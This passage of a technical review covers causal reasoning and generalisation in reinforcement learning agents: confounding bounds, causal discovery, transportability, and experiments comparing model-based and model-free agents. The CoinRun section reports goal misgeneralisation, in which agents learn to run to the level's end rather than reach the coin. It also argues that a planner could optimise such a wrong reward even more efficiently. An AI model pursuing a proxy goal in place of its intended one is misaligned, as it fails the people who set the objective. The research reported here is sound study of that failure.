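Analysts can narrow the ranges by assuming a limit on the strength of confounding, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. Zeng and colleagues measure this strength by comparing how the group that received an option and the group that didn't would each fare under it. If the analyst assumes that these groups differ by at most 0.1, the ranges are 0.49 to 0.59 for treating and 0.70 to 0.80 for not treating. The ranges meet when the assumed limit reaches 0.21, so the conclusion that treatment does harm depends on the true differences being smaller than that. Here they are larger, at 0.32 and 0.40.

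*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* suggests deploying a policy only if the lower limit of its range of possible values exceeds a set threshold. Limited data widens these ranges further, but *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that use proxies and instruments to produce intervals that still contain the true value with a guaranteed probability.

### What identifies causal structure

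All of these corrections require some knowledge of which variables influence which. We can learn part of this from passive records by checking which variables are independent. Suppose cold thickens a machine's oil and thick oil makes the machine jam. Once we know how thick the oil is, knowing the temperature doesn't help us predict jams any further. The same would be true if both influences ran the other way, so this pattern doesn't settle their direction. But if cold and dust are unrelated and each causes jams, they become correlated among jammed machines, and from this we can infer the direction of both influences.

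Kori and Russo note that passive data generally identify a causal graph only up to a class of graphs with the same independences. Even this requires assumptions, including *causal sufficiency*, which means that no hidden variable causes two of the recorded ones, and *faithfulness*, which rules out causal links whose effects cancel in the data.

Time order settles the direction of many causal links, since tomorrow's stock can't cause today's order. But it doesn't rule out a common cause. In the building with the lever, the lamp lit before the door opened but had no influence on it.

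Interventions can separate these cases, and even occasional random actions help. Suppose the hospital's doctors toss a coin to decide treatment for 20% of patients and follow their habits for the rest. The overall averages are then 0.57 for treated patients and 0.71 for untreated ones, still in the wrong order. But an analyst who knows which patients were in the 20% can get the right answer by using only those patients' records.

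In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) mixed random actions into demonstrations by simulated agents. In all three coordination tasks, the recovered causal graph became more accurate as the share of random actions increased. The agents' intentions are hidden confounders. Ghosh assumes that they create misleading links only between variables in the same time step and that physical effects take at least one step, so the program can delete every same-step link. Models with better graphs also predicted better, but not when Ghosh compared models trained with the same amount of randomness.

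An agent that cannot intervene can still learn about causal structure from varied environments. Deng and colleagues describe how a causal model splits a joint distribution into separate mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes. In the workshop where cold causes jams, half of all days are cold, and the machine jams with probability 0.7 on cold days and 0.1 on warm ones. If 80% of days are cold in winter, the chance of a jam on a cold day is still 0.7, but the share of jams that happen on cold days rises from 0.875 to 0.97. Only the probability of the effect given its cause stays the same. This reasoning fails if winter also changes the machine, for example because the owner switches to a thinner oil.

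Assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can also determine which of two variables causes the other. Zeng and colleagues describe methods that assume an effect is a function of its causes plus independent noise. For many functions and kinds of noise, no model of that form fits when cause and effect are swapped.

### Learning what many environments share

The theorems about robust agents prove that these agents must have learned a causal model, but they don't establish how much data this takes. *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) bounds the data needed for a large, possibly infinite, set of environments that share part of their dynamics. The agent explores a few of them without rewards. It then receives a reward function for an environment it has never seen, and must plan a good policy without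 first acting in it.

In Mutti and colleagues' example, each environment is a person. The state consists of the person's weight and academic performance, and the actions set hours of exercise, sleep and study, vegetables in the diet, and caffeine. Study affects academic performance in everybody, while caffeine affects weight only in some people. They use "causal" only for links that all environments share, although caffeine's effect on one person's weight is also causal in the ordinary sense.

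Two quantities describe the shared structure:

- The *sparseness* Z is the largest number of current features (of the state or action) that directly influence any one feature of the next state in the shared graph.
- The *unshared part* λ limits how far the shared transition probabilities can be from those of any one environment. If λ = 0, the shared model describes every environment completely.

The algorithm samples transitions in each of M training environments, choosing states and actions uniformly at random. For every pair of a feature of the current state and a feature of the next state, it tests whether they are independent and links them if they are not. It keeps only the links that appear in all M environments. It then estimates the probabilities of each next-state feature by counting outcomes for every combination of values of its direct causes, using data from a mixture of the environments.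 Multiplying these probabilities gives the shared transition model, which a planner combines with the new reward.

Suppose the state has d features with n possible values each, a task lasts H steps, and ε is the permitted loss from estimation errors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs at most about

M H⁶ d³ Z² n^(5Z+3) / ε²

samples. This is polynomial in the number of features, so doubling d multiplies the bound by 8, whereas a full table would grow exponentially.

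The bound grows exponentially in Z because a feature with Z direct causes has n^Z combinations of causes, and the agent needs data on each. Learning the model to a given accuracy takes a number of samples proportional to n^(3Z+1). Planning can magnify the model's errors by a factor proportional to n^(Z+1), so the model must be more accurate by the same factor. The number of samples grows with the square of the accuracy, which adds 2Z + 2 to the exponent and brings the total to n^(5Z+3). With three values per feature, this is 6,561 for one direct cause, about 1.6 million for two and about 387 million for three.

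#### The error that training data cannot remove

Even with unlimited training data, the bound on the agent's loss includes a further term:

2λH³d · n^(2Z+1)

This term comes from the unshared part of the dynamics. If caffeine raises one person's weight and has no effect on another's, an agent that has only studied other people can't know which kind of person it is advising until it observes that person.

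The formula is very pessimistic. With two state features that each take three values, Z = 2 and a task of ten steps, it comes to 972,000 × λ. The total reward can't exceed 10, so the guarantee is informative only if λ is below about 0.00001. In a small simulation with three training environments, the algorithm did much better than the formula guarantees. Given enough samples, it recovered the exact shared graph and came close to the optimal values in an unseen environment.

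Learning each environment separately can also need less data. For problems that fit in a table, Mutti and colleagues compare their bound on the data required with the minimum amount needed to explore each environment separately. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, their bound is lower only if there are more than about 200,000 environments for each one used in training.

The guarantee also assumes that the training environments have no links in common except those that all environments share, and that their individual peculiarities average out. The agent must be able to start from any state it chooses, as in a simulator. Because the algorithm tests features in pairs, it can also miss some links. If a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, the lamp is independent of either switch alone, so the algorithm would find no link. The guarantee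 therefore also needs an assumption, like faithfulness, that excludes such cases.

### Which mechanisms carry over

*Transportability* is the theory of which causal knowledge remains valid in a new setting. The averages in the hospital's records don't carry over well, because they combine the drug's effects with the doctors' habits in choosing whom to treat. If a second hospital has the same patients and the same drug, but its doctors treat half of each severity group, its averages will be 0.70 and 0.55 instead of 0.54 and 0.75. The four recovery rates by severity will be the same at both hospitals.

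*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) uses *selection diagrams* to work out what an agent can reuse. A selection diagram is a causal graph with a marker pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the old and new settings. To check whether the effect of an action carries over, the analyst removes the arrows into the action and holds certain measured variables fixed. If no marker can then influence the outcome, the effect carries over for each value of those variables.

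Suppose 80% of patients at a third hospital are severe cases. The marker points at severity and can influence recovery only through it, so the recovery rates by severity also apply there. The hospital only needs to count its severe cases. Treating every patient would give a recovery rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, compared with 0.40 for treating nobody.

If the third hospital has a different strain of the disease, the marker points at recovery itself, and the old rates may be wrong even for patients of equal severity. Liao and colleagues draw the same distinction for policies. If only the mix of cases changes, a policy whose inputs include the relevant differences between cases remains optimal, although the old data may contain too few of the cases that are now common. The best action in the same case may change if the reward mechanism does.

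An agent can sometimes get all the right mechanisms by combining sources, even when no single source has them all. Suppose a drug produces a high blood level in 90% of adults and 40% of children, and patients with the disease recover with probability 0.8 at a high level and 0.5 at a low one. The agent can learn the recovery probabilities from records of adults with the disease, and children's blood levels from records of children who take the drug for another disease. It can then predict that 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62% of treated children with the disease will recover, compared with 77% of adults.

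Liao and colleagues extend this method to confounded records by adding instruments and proxies. They choose the policy with the highest worst-case value, given the remaining statistical uncertainty. In one-step problems with suitable linear models, the resulting policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records.

That guarantee holds only if the markers are in the right places. If children also recover less often than adults at the same blood level, the prediction of 62% is too high, and neither set of records would reveal the mistake.

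## Experiments comparing model-based and model-free agents on unseen tasks

An agent can learn one task quickly and still be unable to do anything else. Most experimental benchmarks, like sample complexity, measure only the speed of learning. In Atari 100k, for example, an agent takes 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games and is then scored on the same games. *Learning Transformer-Based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) reports a mean score of 162% and a median of 77% for TWISTER, an agent with a world model, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. These scores are evidence of *sample efficiency* (learning a lot from little data) but provide almost no evidence about *generalisation*, because the agent never faces a game it hasn't practised.

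Anand and colleagues compared model-based and model-free agents in Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates the levels. They trained MuZero, a model-based agent, on different numbers of levels per game and tested it on new ones. Scores are scaled so that 0 is a reference minimum for each game and 1 is a reference maximum.

| Training levels per game | MuZero on training levels | MuZero on new levels |
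|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 |

A benchmark with the same levels for training and testing would have rated these four agents as equals.

### What planning adds to MuZero

MuZero uses search to produce training targets for its policy network, to choose actions while it gathers data, and to choose actions at test time. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and the control of three simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full agent.

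| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (looks one step ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from planning during training. An agent that planned only during training and then acted using its policy network alone kept nine tenths of the full score. Search depth made little difference in most tasks, and looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

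When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulated sequences per move at test time from between 10 and 50 to 625, the median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. Errors in the learned model may explain the fall, but replacing that model with a perfect simulator raised the score by only about 2 points. The remaining weakness was in the learned values that MuZero uses where its search stops. Suppose a good move is worth 10, and a rarely tried move is worth 2 but the agent estimates it at 12. MuZero's normal search rarely considers the second move, because the policy network gives it a low probability. A search that tries every move equally will choose it because of its inflated estimate. When Hamrick and colleagues used such a search, performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator.

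Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tested them on new mazes. Searching with the learned model gave very slight gains, which turned into losses beyond 125 simulated sequences. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the test mazes. These results challenge the idea that models are what make agents generalise. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search can't make up for a policy and values that generalise poorly, and that an agent may not need a model if its policy and values already generalise well.

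### A matched comparison on new levels

Hamrick and colleagues did not include a fully model-free agent in their comparison. Anand and colleagues built one by removing MuZero's model-based parts. The resulting Q-learner kept MuZero's code, network architecture and replay strategy, but trained on a Q-learning target and chose the action with the highest value, apart from occasional random moves. Both agents trained for 30 million frames on 500 levels of each Procgen game, at the hard setting.

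| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Q-learner that also learns a model | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| The same, with image reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive learning | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Matching the code matters because the 0.14 gap between MuZero and the Q-learner is no larger than gaps between model-free agents. PPO, a standard model-free method, scored 0.22 in earlier work despite training for 200 million frames.

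The agent in the second row learned a five-step model like MuZero's but never planned with it. Learning the model changed the network's internal representation, which raised the score on new levels from 0.36 to 0.45. Planning raised it further to 0.50. Nearly two thirds of MuZero's advantage therefore came from learning the model, and about one third from planning with it.

The other rows add *self-supervised* training signals, which come from the observations instead of from rewards. Image reconstruction trains the network to redraw the screen, contrastive learning trains it to pick the true next frame from a set of alternatives, and self-prediction trains it to predict its own later representation. All three helped, and the Q-learner with a model and image reconstruction scored slightly higher than plain MuZero, though the two agents' results overlapped across repeated runs.

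MuZero's model can omit details that matter. In the game Chaser, its representation captured the character's current position, but its predictions five steps ahead did not capture the character's position then. MuZero scored 0.24 on new levels, and adding contrastive learning raised this to 0.89. In Fruitbot, MuZero planned with a poor model and scored 0.31, worse than the 0.69 of the Q-learner, which does not plan. Adding image reconstruction raised MuZero's score to 0.57.

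The training scores complicate the claim that planning improves generalisation. MuZero scored higher than the Q-learner on new levels because it had learned the training levels better. Its score dropped by 0.22 between training levels and new ones, while the Q-learner's dropped by 0.15, although the Q-learner's random moves may have lowered its training score and hidden part of its drop. The evidence that self-supervision improves generalisation is stronger, because among agents with equal training scores, those with self-supervision generally did better on new levels.

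Self-supervision helped MuZero more when it trained on more levels. Image reconstruction, a form of self-supervision, raised its score on new levels from 0.07 to 0.12 with 10 training levels, and from 0.68 to 0.93 with unlimited levels. Several of these figures come from single runs, and Anand and colleagues varied the number of levels only for versions of MuZero, so the results don't establish whether a Q-learner needs more levels than a planner.

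### From new layouts to new tasks

Anand and colleagues tested task generalisation in Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. When only the position of the goal was new, MuZero succeeded in 100% of attempts at reaching, pushing and picking up, and the Q-learner in at least 97.5%, but wholly new tasks were much harder.

| Success rate | Q-learner | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% |
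| New tasks, without practice | 6.8% | 26.5% |
| New tasks, after 10 million frames of practice | 80.1% | 94.1% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| New tasks, without practice | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| New tasks, after 10 million frames of practice | 78.1% | 76.7% |

MuZero was ahead on new tasks without practice but still failed in about three quarters or more of its attempts. Among agents trained on 45 tasks, this lead disappeared after practice. Self-supervision, which had helped a lot in Procgen, made little difference to the success rate on new tasks without practice, or lowered it.

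The argument that a planner only has to replace the old rewards with new ones assumes that the agent knows the new rewards. In Meta-World, nobody told the agents what the new task was. They had to infer it from recent rewards, with a memory of only 15 frames. An agent can't plan for a goal it doesn't know, so the poor result there may not count against the argument. Anand and colleagues suggest that finding the reward may be the main obstacle, and that agents need better ways of exploring.

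They offer two other explanations. The first is that the model learned from data the agent collected while practising the training tasks. If the arm mostly pushed things, the data contain few examples of what happens when the gripper closes, so the model may be wrong about the movements a new task requires. The second is that MuZero's model learns to predict the rewards and values of the training tasks, so it need not represent objects that never affected them. Image reconstruction forces the network to represent the whole scene, so it should have helped if this were the only problem. The experiment doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.

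### Learned models against replay

Anand and colleagues' two agents differed in several ways at once, since MuZero used planning both to learn and to act. Young and colleagues varied only the source of the training experience. Their agents all learned action values with the same deep Q-learning method, some from stored experience and others from experience generated by a learned model. Each update used 320 steps, either drawn from the replay memory or generated by the model as 32 ten-step sequences.

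In one environment, every episode took place in a new maze. In another, the agent had to switch on all the buttons in a small grid, and stepping on a lit button switched it off again. Both environments are factored. For example, each button works the same way whatever the state of the others. As the mazes grew or the number of buttons rose, a simple learned model began to outperform experience replay, and its advantage was larger with 100,000 steps of experience than with a million. A more flexible model did well with a million steps but much worse with 100,000. A learned model therefore reduces the data an agent needs only if the model itself can generalise from the data available.

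In a third environment, each action starts a pulse at the bottom of one of several pipes, and the pulse climbs one cell per step and vanishes at the top. The agent earns a reward only when pulses reach the tops of all the pipes at the same time. With nine pipes, the chance of finding the right sequence at random is 1 in 9⁹, or about 1 in 387 million. In some of the harder versions, agents with learned models did better than agents with a perfect one. The learned models wrongly predicted some reward when most of the pulses arrived together, so the agents could improve step by step. Agents succeeded sooner with a moderately trained model than with one that had trained longer and become more accurate. A model-based agent can therefore score highly even when its model is wrong.

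Training on data generated by a model can also fail in unseen environments. Young and colleagues tested agents in two-wall mazes. With real steps from only one square of the test maze, an agent trained on ten-step imagined sequences learned the route, but one trained on one-step sequences failed. With no data from the test maze, both failed because the imagined sequences always started from recorded states. Young and colleagues point out that an agent could avoid this by using its model to plan when it arrives in the new maze.

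### Model-free agents that learn to predict

The Procgen results raised the possibility that a model is most useful for the representation it produces. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) presents MR.Q, an agent built on that hypothesis. MR.Q converts each state and action into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. It learns embeddings from which a linear formula can predict the reward, the next state's embedding and whether the episode ends. A value function and a policy then take the embeddings as input and learn by ordinary model-free updates. MR.Q is model-free in how it chooses and improves its actions, because it never searches ahead or trains on imagined experience, but it does learn something about dynamics.

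MR.Q's design is motivated by theory for the case where values are a linear function of the embedding. In that case, learning the values directly gives the same answer as calculating them from a learned linear model, and their error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a combination of the errors in predicting rewards and embeddings. MR.Q relaxes the linear assumption in practice, so the bound does not guarantee its results.

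The model-based baselines were DreamerV3, which trains its policy on sequences generated by its learned model, and TD-MPC2, which uses its learned model to plan a short way ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that TD-MPC2, using a single configuration, had earlier outperformed both DreamerV3 and SAC, a model-free agent, on 104 simulated control tasks. The performance of a single TD-MPC2 agent trained on 80 tasks together rose steadily as its model grew from 1 million to 317 million parameters.

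Fujimoto and colleagues compared the agents in 118 environments: 5 locomotion tasks from the Gym benchmark, 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite in two versions (with body measurements or images as input), and 57 Atari games. MR.Q used the same settings throughout. It had the highest average score in both versions of the control suite and scored slightly below a specialised model-free agent in Gym. DreamerV3 scored highest on Atari, with 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q, but failed to learn the control suite's simulated dog and humanoid tasks. Removing the predictive training from MR.Q lowered its average score by 0.56 in Gym, on a scale where an older model-free agent scores 1, and by 0.78 in Atari, on a scale where a human scores 1.

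This is good evidence that an agent can get much of a model's benefit without planning, but weaker evidence about why one agent beats another. DreamerV3's lead on Atari could come from its imagined training, its larger network or settings that happen to suit those games. Settings alone can make a large difference. Changing how MR.Q measures its errors in predicting rewards raised its Gym score by 0.10 and lowered its Atari score by 0.79. The ranking could also change if every agent had equal computing time instead of the same number of steps, because DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 do far more calculation per step than MR.Q. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of search more cleanly by adding it to MR.Q and removing it from TD-MPC2, which has a similar architecture.

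All 118 environments also use the same task for training and testing, so they can't show whether planning helps with unseen tasks. *Minecraft* is a closer test because it generates a new world for every episode. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every DreamerV3 agent trained there found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples, while none of the strong agents it was compared with found any. In further experiments, DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on predicting rewards and values. Each episode had new terrain but the same goal, so the result concerns procedural generalisation.

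Its successor, Dreamer 4, found diamonds without any practice in the game. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it learned a world model with 2 billion parameters from recorded play and then trained its policy inside that model. It substantially outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. An agent that imitated the recorded play did better with the world model's representations than with those of the language model Gemma 3 or when trained from scratch. Training inside the world model improved on imitation further. These comparisons are with imitation and do not include a Q-learner of the same size and computing budget.

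### Planning when the goal is known

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods in mazes after training them on recorded movements without rewards. The agents were shown their goal, which removed the obstacle that Anand and colleagues suspected in Meta-World. Five of the methods were model-free. The sixth learned a model and planned with it by searching for actions whose predicted result was close to the goal in the network's internal representation.

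When the agents learned from 3 million steps of varied movement in a pair of rooms, the planner reached 80% of its goals, while the five model-free methods reached between 86% and 100%. With only a few thousand steps, the planner did best. It was also the only method that reliably reached goals in unfamiliar mazes after training on as few as five layouts, although all six methods could reach 100% of goals when the layout stayed the same. Sobal and colleagues then changed the task from reaching a target to escaping a pursuer. The planner only had to maximise the distance it had previously minimised, and it escaped more successfully than HILP, the one model-free method that could attempt the new task.

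Hamrick and colleagues' planner had gained little in new mazes, but it relied on a policy and values from the old ones. Sobal and colleagues' planner needed only its model and a measure of distance to the goal, though evaluating it took about 100 times as long as evaluating the model-free methods. It also did worse than HILP when no recorded movement passed through the door between the two rooms, reaching 34% of goals in the other room while HILP reached all of them. HILP could connect separate recordings because it learns a representation in which distance corresponds to the number of steps between two states.

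A model can also fail in a new place even when the rules stay the same. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two kinds of world model in one room of a four-room grid and tested their predictions in the other rooms. The models made larger errors when given the agent's coordinates and direction than when given the distances to nearby obstacles. One step forward has the same effect in every open space, but a network that has only seen coordinates from 1 to 10 may predict badly at 15. Mesbah and Wu chose the distance input to suit this particular change, so they regard the result as optimistic. One of the two methods, TD-MPC, learns its own representation, but doing so did not automatically remove the problem.

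An agent can reduce such errors by continuing to train its model in the new environment. Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in random mazes where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and must remember the rest. In the largest two-dimensional mazes, updating the model and policy during each test episode raised DreamerV3's score from 46 to 185 and TWISTER's from 72 to 240, while a human player averaged 201. DreamerV3 barely improved in the smallest mazes because it was already doing well. The experiment compares each model-based agent only with itself, with and without these updates, and it tests adaptation during an episode rather than performance on first entering a maze.

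Agents still struggle when both the goal and the environment are new. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two approaches that infer an unfamiliar reward function from a little experience. Behaviour foundation models build on successor features and estimate the new reward weights from examples. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to work out the next one. In a small grid world, with six episodes to adapt, the behaviour foundation models adapted to new rewards when the environment stayed the same, but failed when training covered several environments. Meta-reinforcement learning could handle variation in both, but only after training on many different reward functions.

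## Experiments with agents that learn or are given an explicit causal model

An agent can match its training data almost perfectly and still rely on the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two neural networks that learn to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. The first network's input shows the road and the dashboard, while the second's shows only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the first network can predict the driver's braking from the light. When this network drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, but the light comes on only when it brakes, so it never starts braking. The second network has to base its braking on pedestrians, and it drives well.

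This failure has become known as *causal confusion*. De Haan and colleagues reproduced it in a hill-climbing task, the one-legged Hopper robot and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the imitator could see. Imitators that saw this action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never did. In Pong, the imitator that saw it was better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing. In a driving experiment they cite, a network that saw the car's recent path also predicted the expert better, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for a network that did not see it.

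Their remedy treats each subset of the variables as a hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions, so 10 variables give 1,024 hypotheses. A single network learns to imitate the expert under all of them, taking as input a list of the variables it may use. The agent then either tries out different subsets and favours variables associated with high reward, or asks the expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to different actions. The researchers report that this takes orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks an expert about states the imitator has reached. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers tested the method in simplified environments, where they had added the misleading variable by hand, and that it needs access to the environment during training.

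Rewards can be ambiguous in the same way. In CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained model-free agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin was moved, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels. It got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, but it did not seek the coin out.

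Training on more varied levels largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues' agents became much more likely to pursue the coin when it was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also collect coins elsewhere.

### Why planning does not prevent these failures

A planner could make the same mistake, although Langosco and colleagues did not test one. Suppose it learns the game's dynamics perfectly, including how far it can jump and what kills it. It must still learn what earns a reward, and both "reaching the right-hand wall" and "touching the coin" fit every training level. If its reward model learns the first rule, planning will make it more efficient at reaching the wall, even when that means running past the coin.

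Dynamics can be ambiguous too, as with the lamp and the lever. A model trained on recordings in which the brake light is on exactly when the brake pedal is pressed could predict that a car with a broken bulb can't stop.

Learning a causal model from the same data would not be enough either, because in the original CoinRun levels the agent cannot tell whether the coin or the wall causes the reward. Levels with randomly placed coins work like interventions on the coin's position, and even a model-free agent can learn from them. An explicit causal model is most likely to help when the data distinguish the possible causes but an ordinary network does not learn the difference.

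### Testing which variables matter

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, give the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. An ordinary neural model is *dense*, meaning it predicts each variable from all the others. Its prediction for door A can therefore go wrong when the clock shows a time that was not in its training data. They built an agent that uses Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), which is meant to remove unnecessary links like the one between the clock and the door.

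For each pair of variables, CDL compares two predictions of variable j at the next step. One uses the action and every current variable, and the other leaves out variable i:

score = average of log [ p(next j | everything) / p(next j | everything except i) ]

Suppose the full prediction gives door A's actual next position a probability of 0.9. If the probability is still 0.9 without the clock, the score is log(1) = 0, and CDL removes the link from the clock to door A. If the probability falls to 0.5 without the action, the score is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, which is above a threshold such as 0.01, so CDL keeps the link from the action. Training a separate network for every pair would take a lot of computation, so CDL uses one network for each predicted variable and hides one input at a time.

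While gathering data, the agent earns a reward for finding situations where the full prediction is more accurate than the one that uses only the links found so far, since this suggests that a link is missing. CDL then sorts the variables into those the agent can change, those that influence what it can change, and the rest, such as the clock, which it drops. For each new task, the agent keeps its dynamics model fixed, learns to predict the new reward and plans with both.

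This test finds some links that a pairwise test would miss. For example, if a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is up, leaving out either switch ruins the prediction. But the test fails when two variables always carry the same information. In the building where a lever both lit a lamp and opened a door, the lamp and the lever always agreed, so leaving out either one would not worsen the prediction of the door, and CDL would remove both links. Wang and colleagues assume that such cases do not occur and that the agent observes the full state.

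#### Results inside and outside the training distribution

The experiment compared CDL with four other ways of learning dynamics: a single dense network, a separate dense network for each variable, a graph neural network that links every pair of objects, and a method that learns links with a penalty on each one. All five were model-based, so it doesn't compare causal models with model-free learning.

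In one environment, when the agent changed the colour of one of 10 objects, this could change the colours of others. CDL correctly classified between 99.1% and 100% of the possible links, depending on how the objects were connected. The other environment was a table with a robot arm and three cubes, plus three markers that moved at random and had no effect on anything. CDL's accuracy there was 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for the penalty method. But most pairs of variables have no link, so high accuracy is easier to achieve, and CDL found only 61% of the true links. It often missed the effect of a cube blocking the arm, because this rarely happened. These figures are also somewhat generous, because the researchers used the true graph to choose the threshold for the final scoring.

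All the methods predicted about equally well on states like those in training. The researchers then moved the markers, or the coloured objects, to positions never seen in training and scored the predictions for variables that don't depend on those positions. CDL's accuracy hardly changed, while the accuracy of dense models fell by 60–90% in some of the more complex environments. On new tasks such as lifting and stacking cubes, CDL learned from fewer samples than the other methods and performed best in unfamiliar states. Its advantage in learning speed was less clear on simpler tasks, such as reaching a position.

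The test of unfamiliar states favours CDL because it changes only variables that a good model should ignore. The changes were also extreme. In the environment with coloured objects, positions stayed close to 0 during training, but the main test drew them from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000. At a standard deviation of 100, the graph neural network still performed about as well as CDL when the objects' colours were connected in the simplest way. But on the robot's table, it did much worse than CDL even after small changes.

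Most of CDL's advantage therefore comes from sparsity (using few links), provided the links are the right ones. In the simplest version of the environment with coloured objects, another sparse method, which allows each variable only one cause at a time, fell from 88.0% accuracy to 35.7% on unfamiliar states, while CDL stayed at 97.3%. The simulator supplied the variables, such as the position of each cube, to every method in the main comparison, so they don't explain CDL's lead, but CDL needed them to run its tests.

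Causal direction contributed little, because CDL assumes that earlier variables influence later ones, and the dense models also predict forwards in time. CDL can miss influences that act within a single step. In one version of the colour environment, changing the first object's colour changes the second's, which changes the third's, and so on, all before the agent's next observation. Wang and colleagues explain that an object's new colour doesn't depend on its neighbour's old colour. A graph with no links between the objects' colours therefore counts as fully correct, although the colours do influence one another.

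### Learning the rules of a game

The strongest results for speed of learning come from an agent that starts with far more knowledge. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, present EMPA, which learns the rules of simple video games in a few hundred steps. EMPA does not have to find objects in an image. It receives a list of the objects, their classes and their positions, and assumes that the game consists of three kinds of rules:

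- how each class of object moves, for example at random or by chasing another class
- what happens when objects of two classes touch, such as one pushing or destroying the other
- what ends the game, such as the last blue object disappearing.

With 10 classes of object, more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games fit this format. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to find the rules that best explain what it has seen. It assumes that the same kind of contact always has the same effect under the same conditions, so after seeing one key open one door, it can generalise to every key and door of those classes.

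EMPA also plans its own experiments. If it has never seen a green object touch a red one, it makes this contact a goal and may plan a long sequence of moves to achieve it. Once it knows how to win, it searches for a winning sequence in its own simulation of the game. It keeps the search manageable by giving itself extra reward for reaching intermediate goals and for moving towards them.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people and with Double DQN, a form of deep Q-learning, on 90 games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so that people couldn't guess its function from its appearance. The researchers measured efficiency as

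(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

An agent that completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times the score of an agent that completes only two levels in 250,000 steps.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games and higher than theirs on about two thirds of all the games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to complete two levels and did not complete the others within a million. In another game, Double DQN completed four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but never completed the fifth, where the obstacles were arranged slightly differently. EMPA avoided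 this failure of procedural generalisation.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of having a causal model, because the games were written in the same rule language that EMPA uses for its hypotheses. EMPA's designers gave it the objects, the possible types of rule and the assumption that objects interact only through contact. A Q-network has to learn all of this from experience, and the researchers say they don't intend Double DQN as a baseline for EMPA. They leave open how well EMPA would work in environments that match its assumptions less closely.

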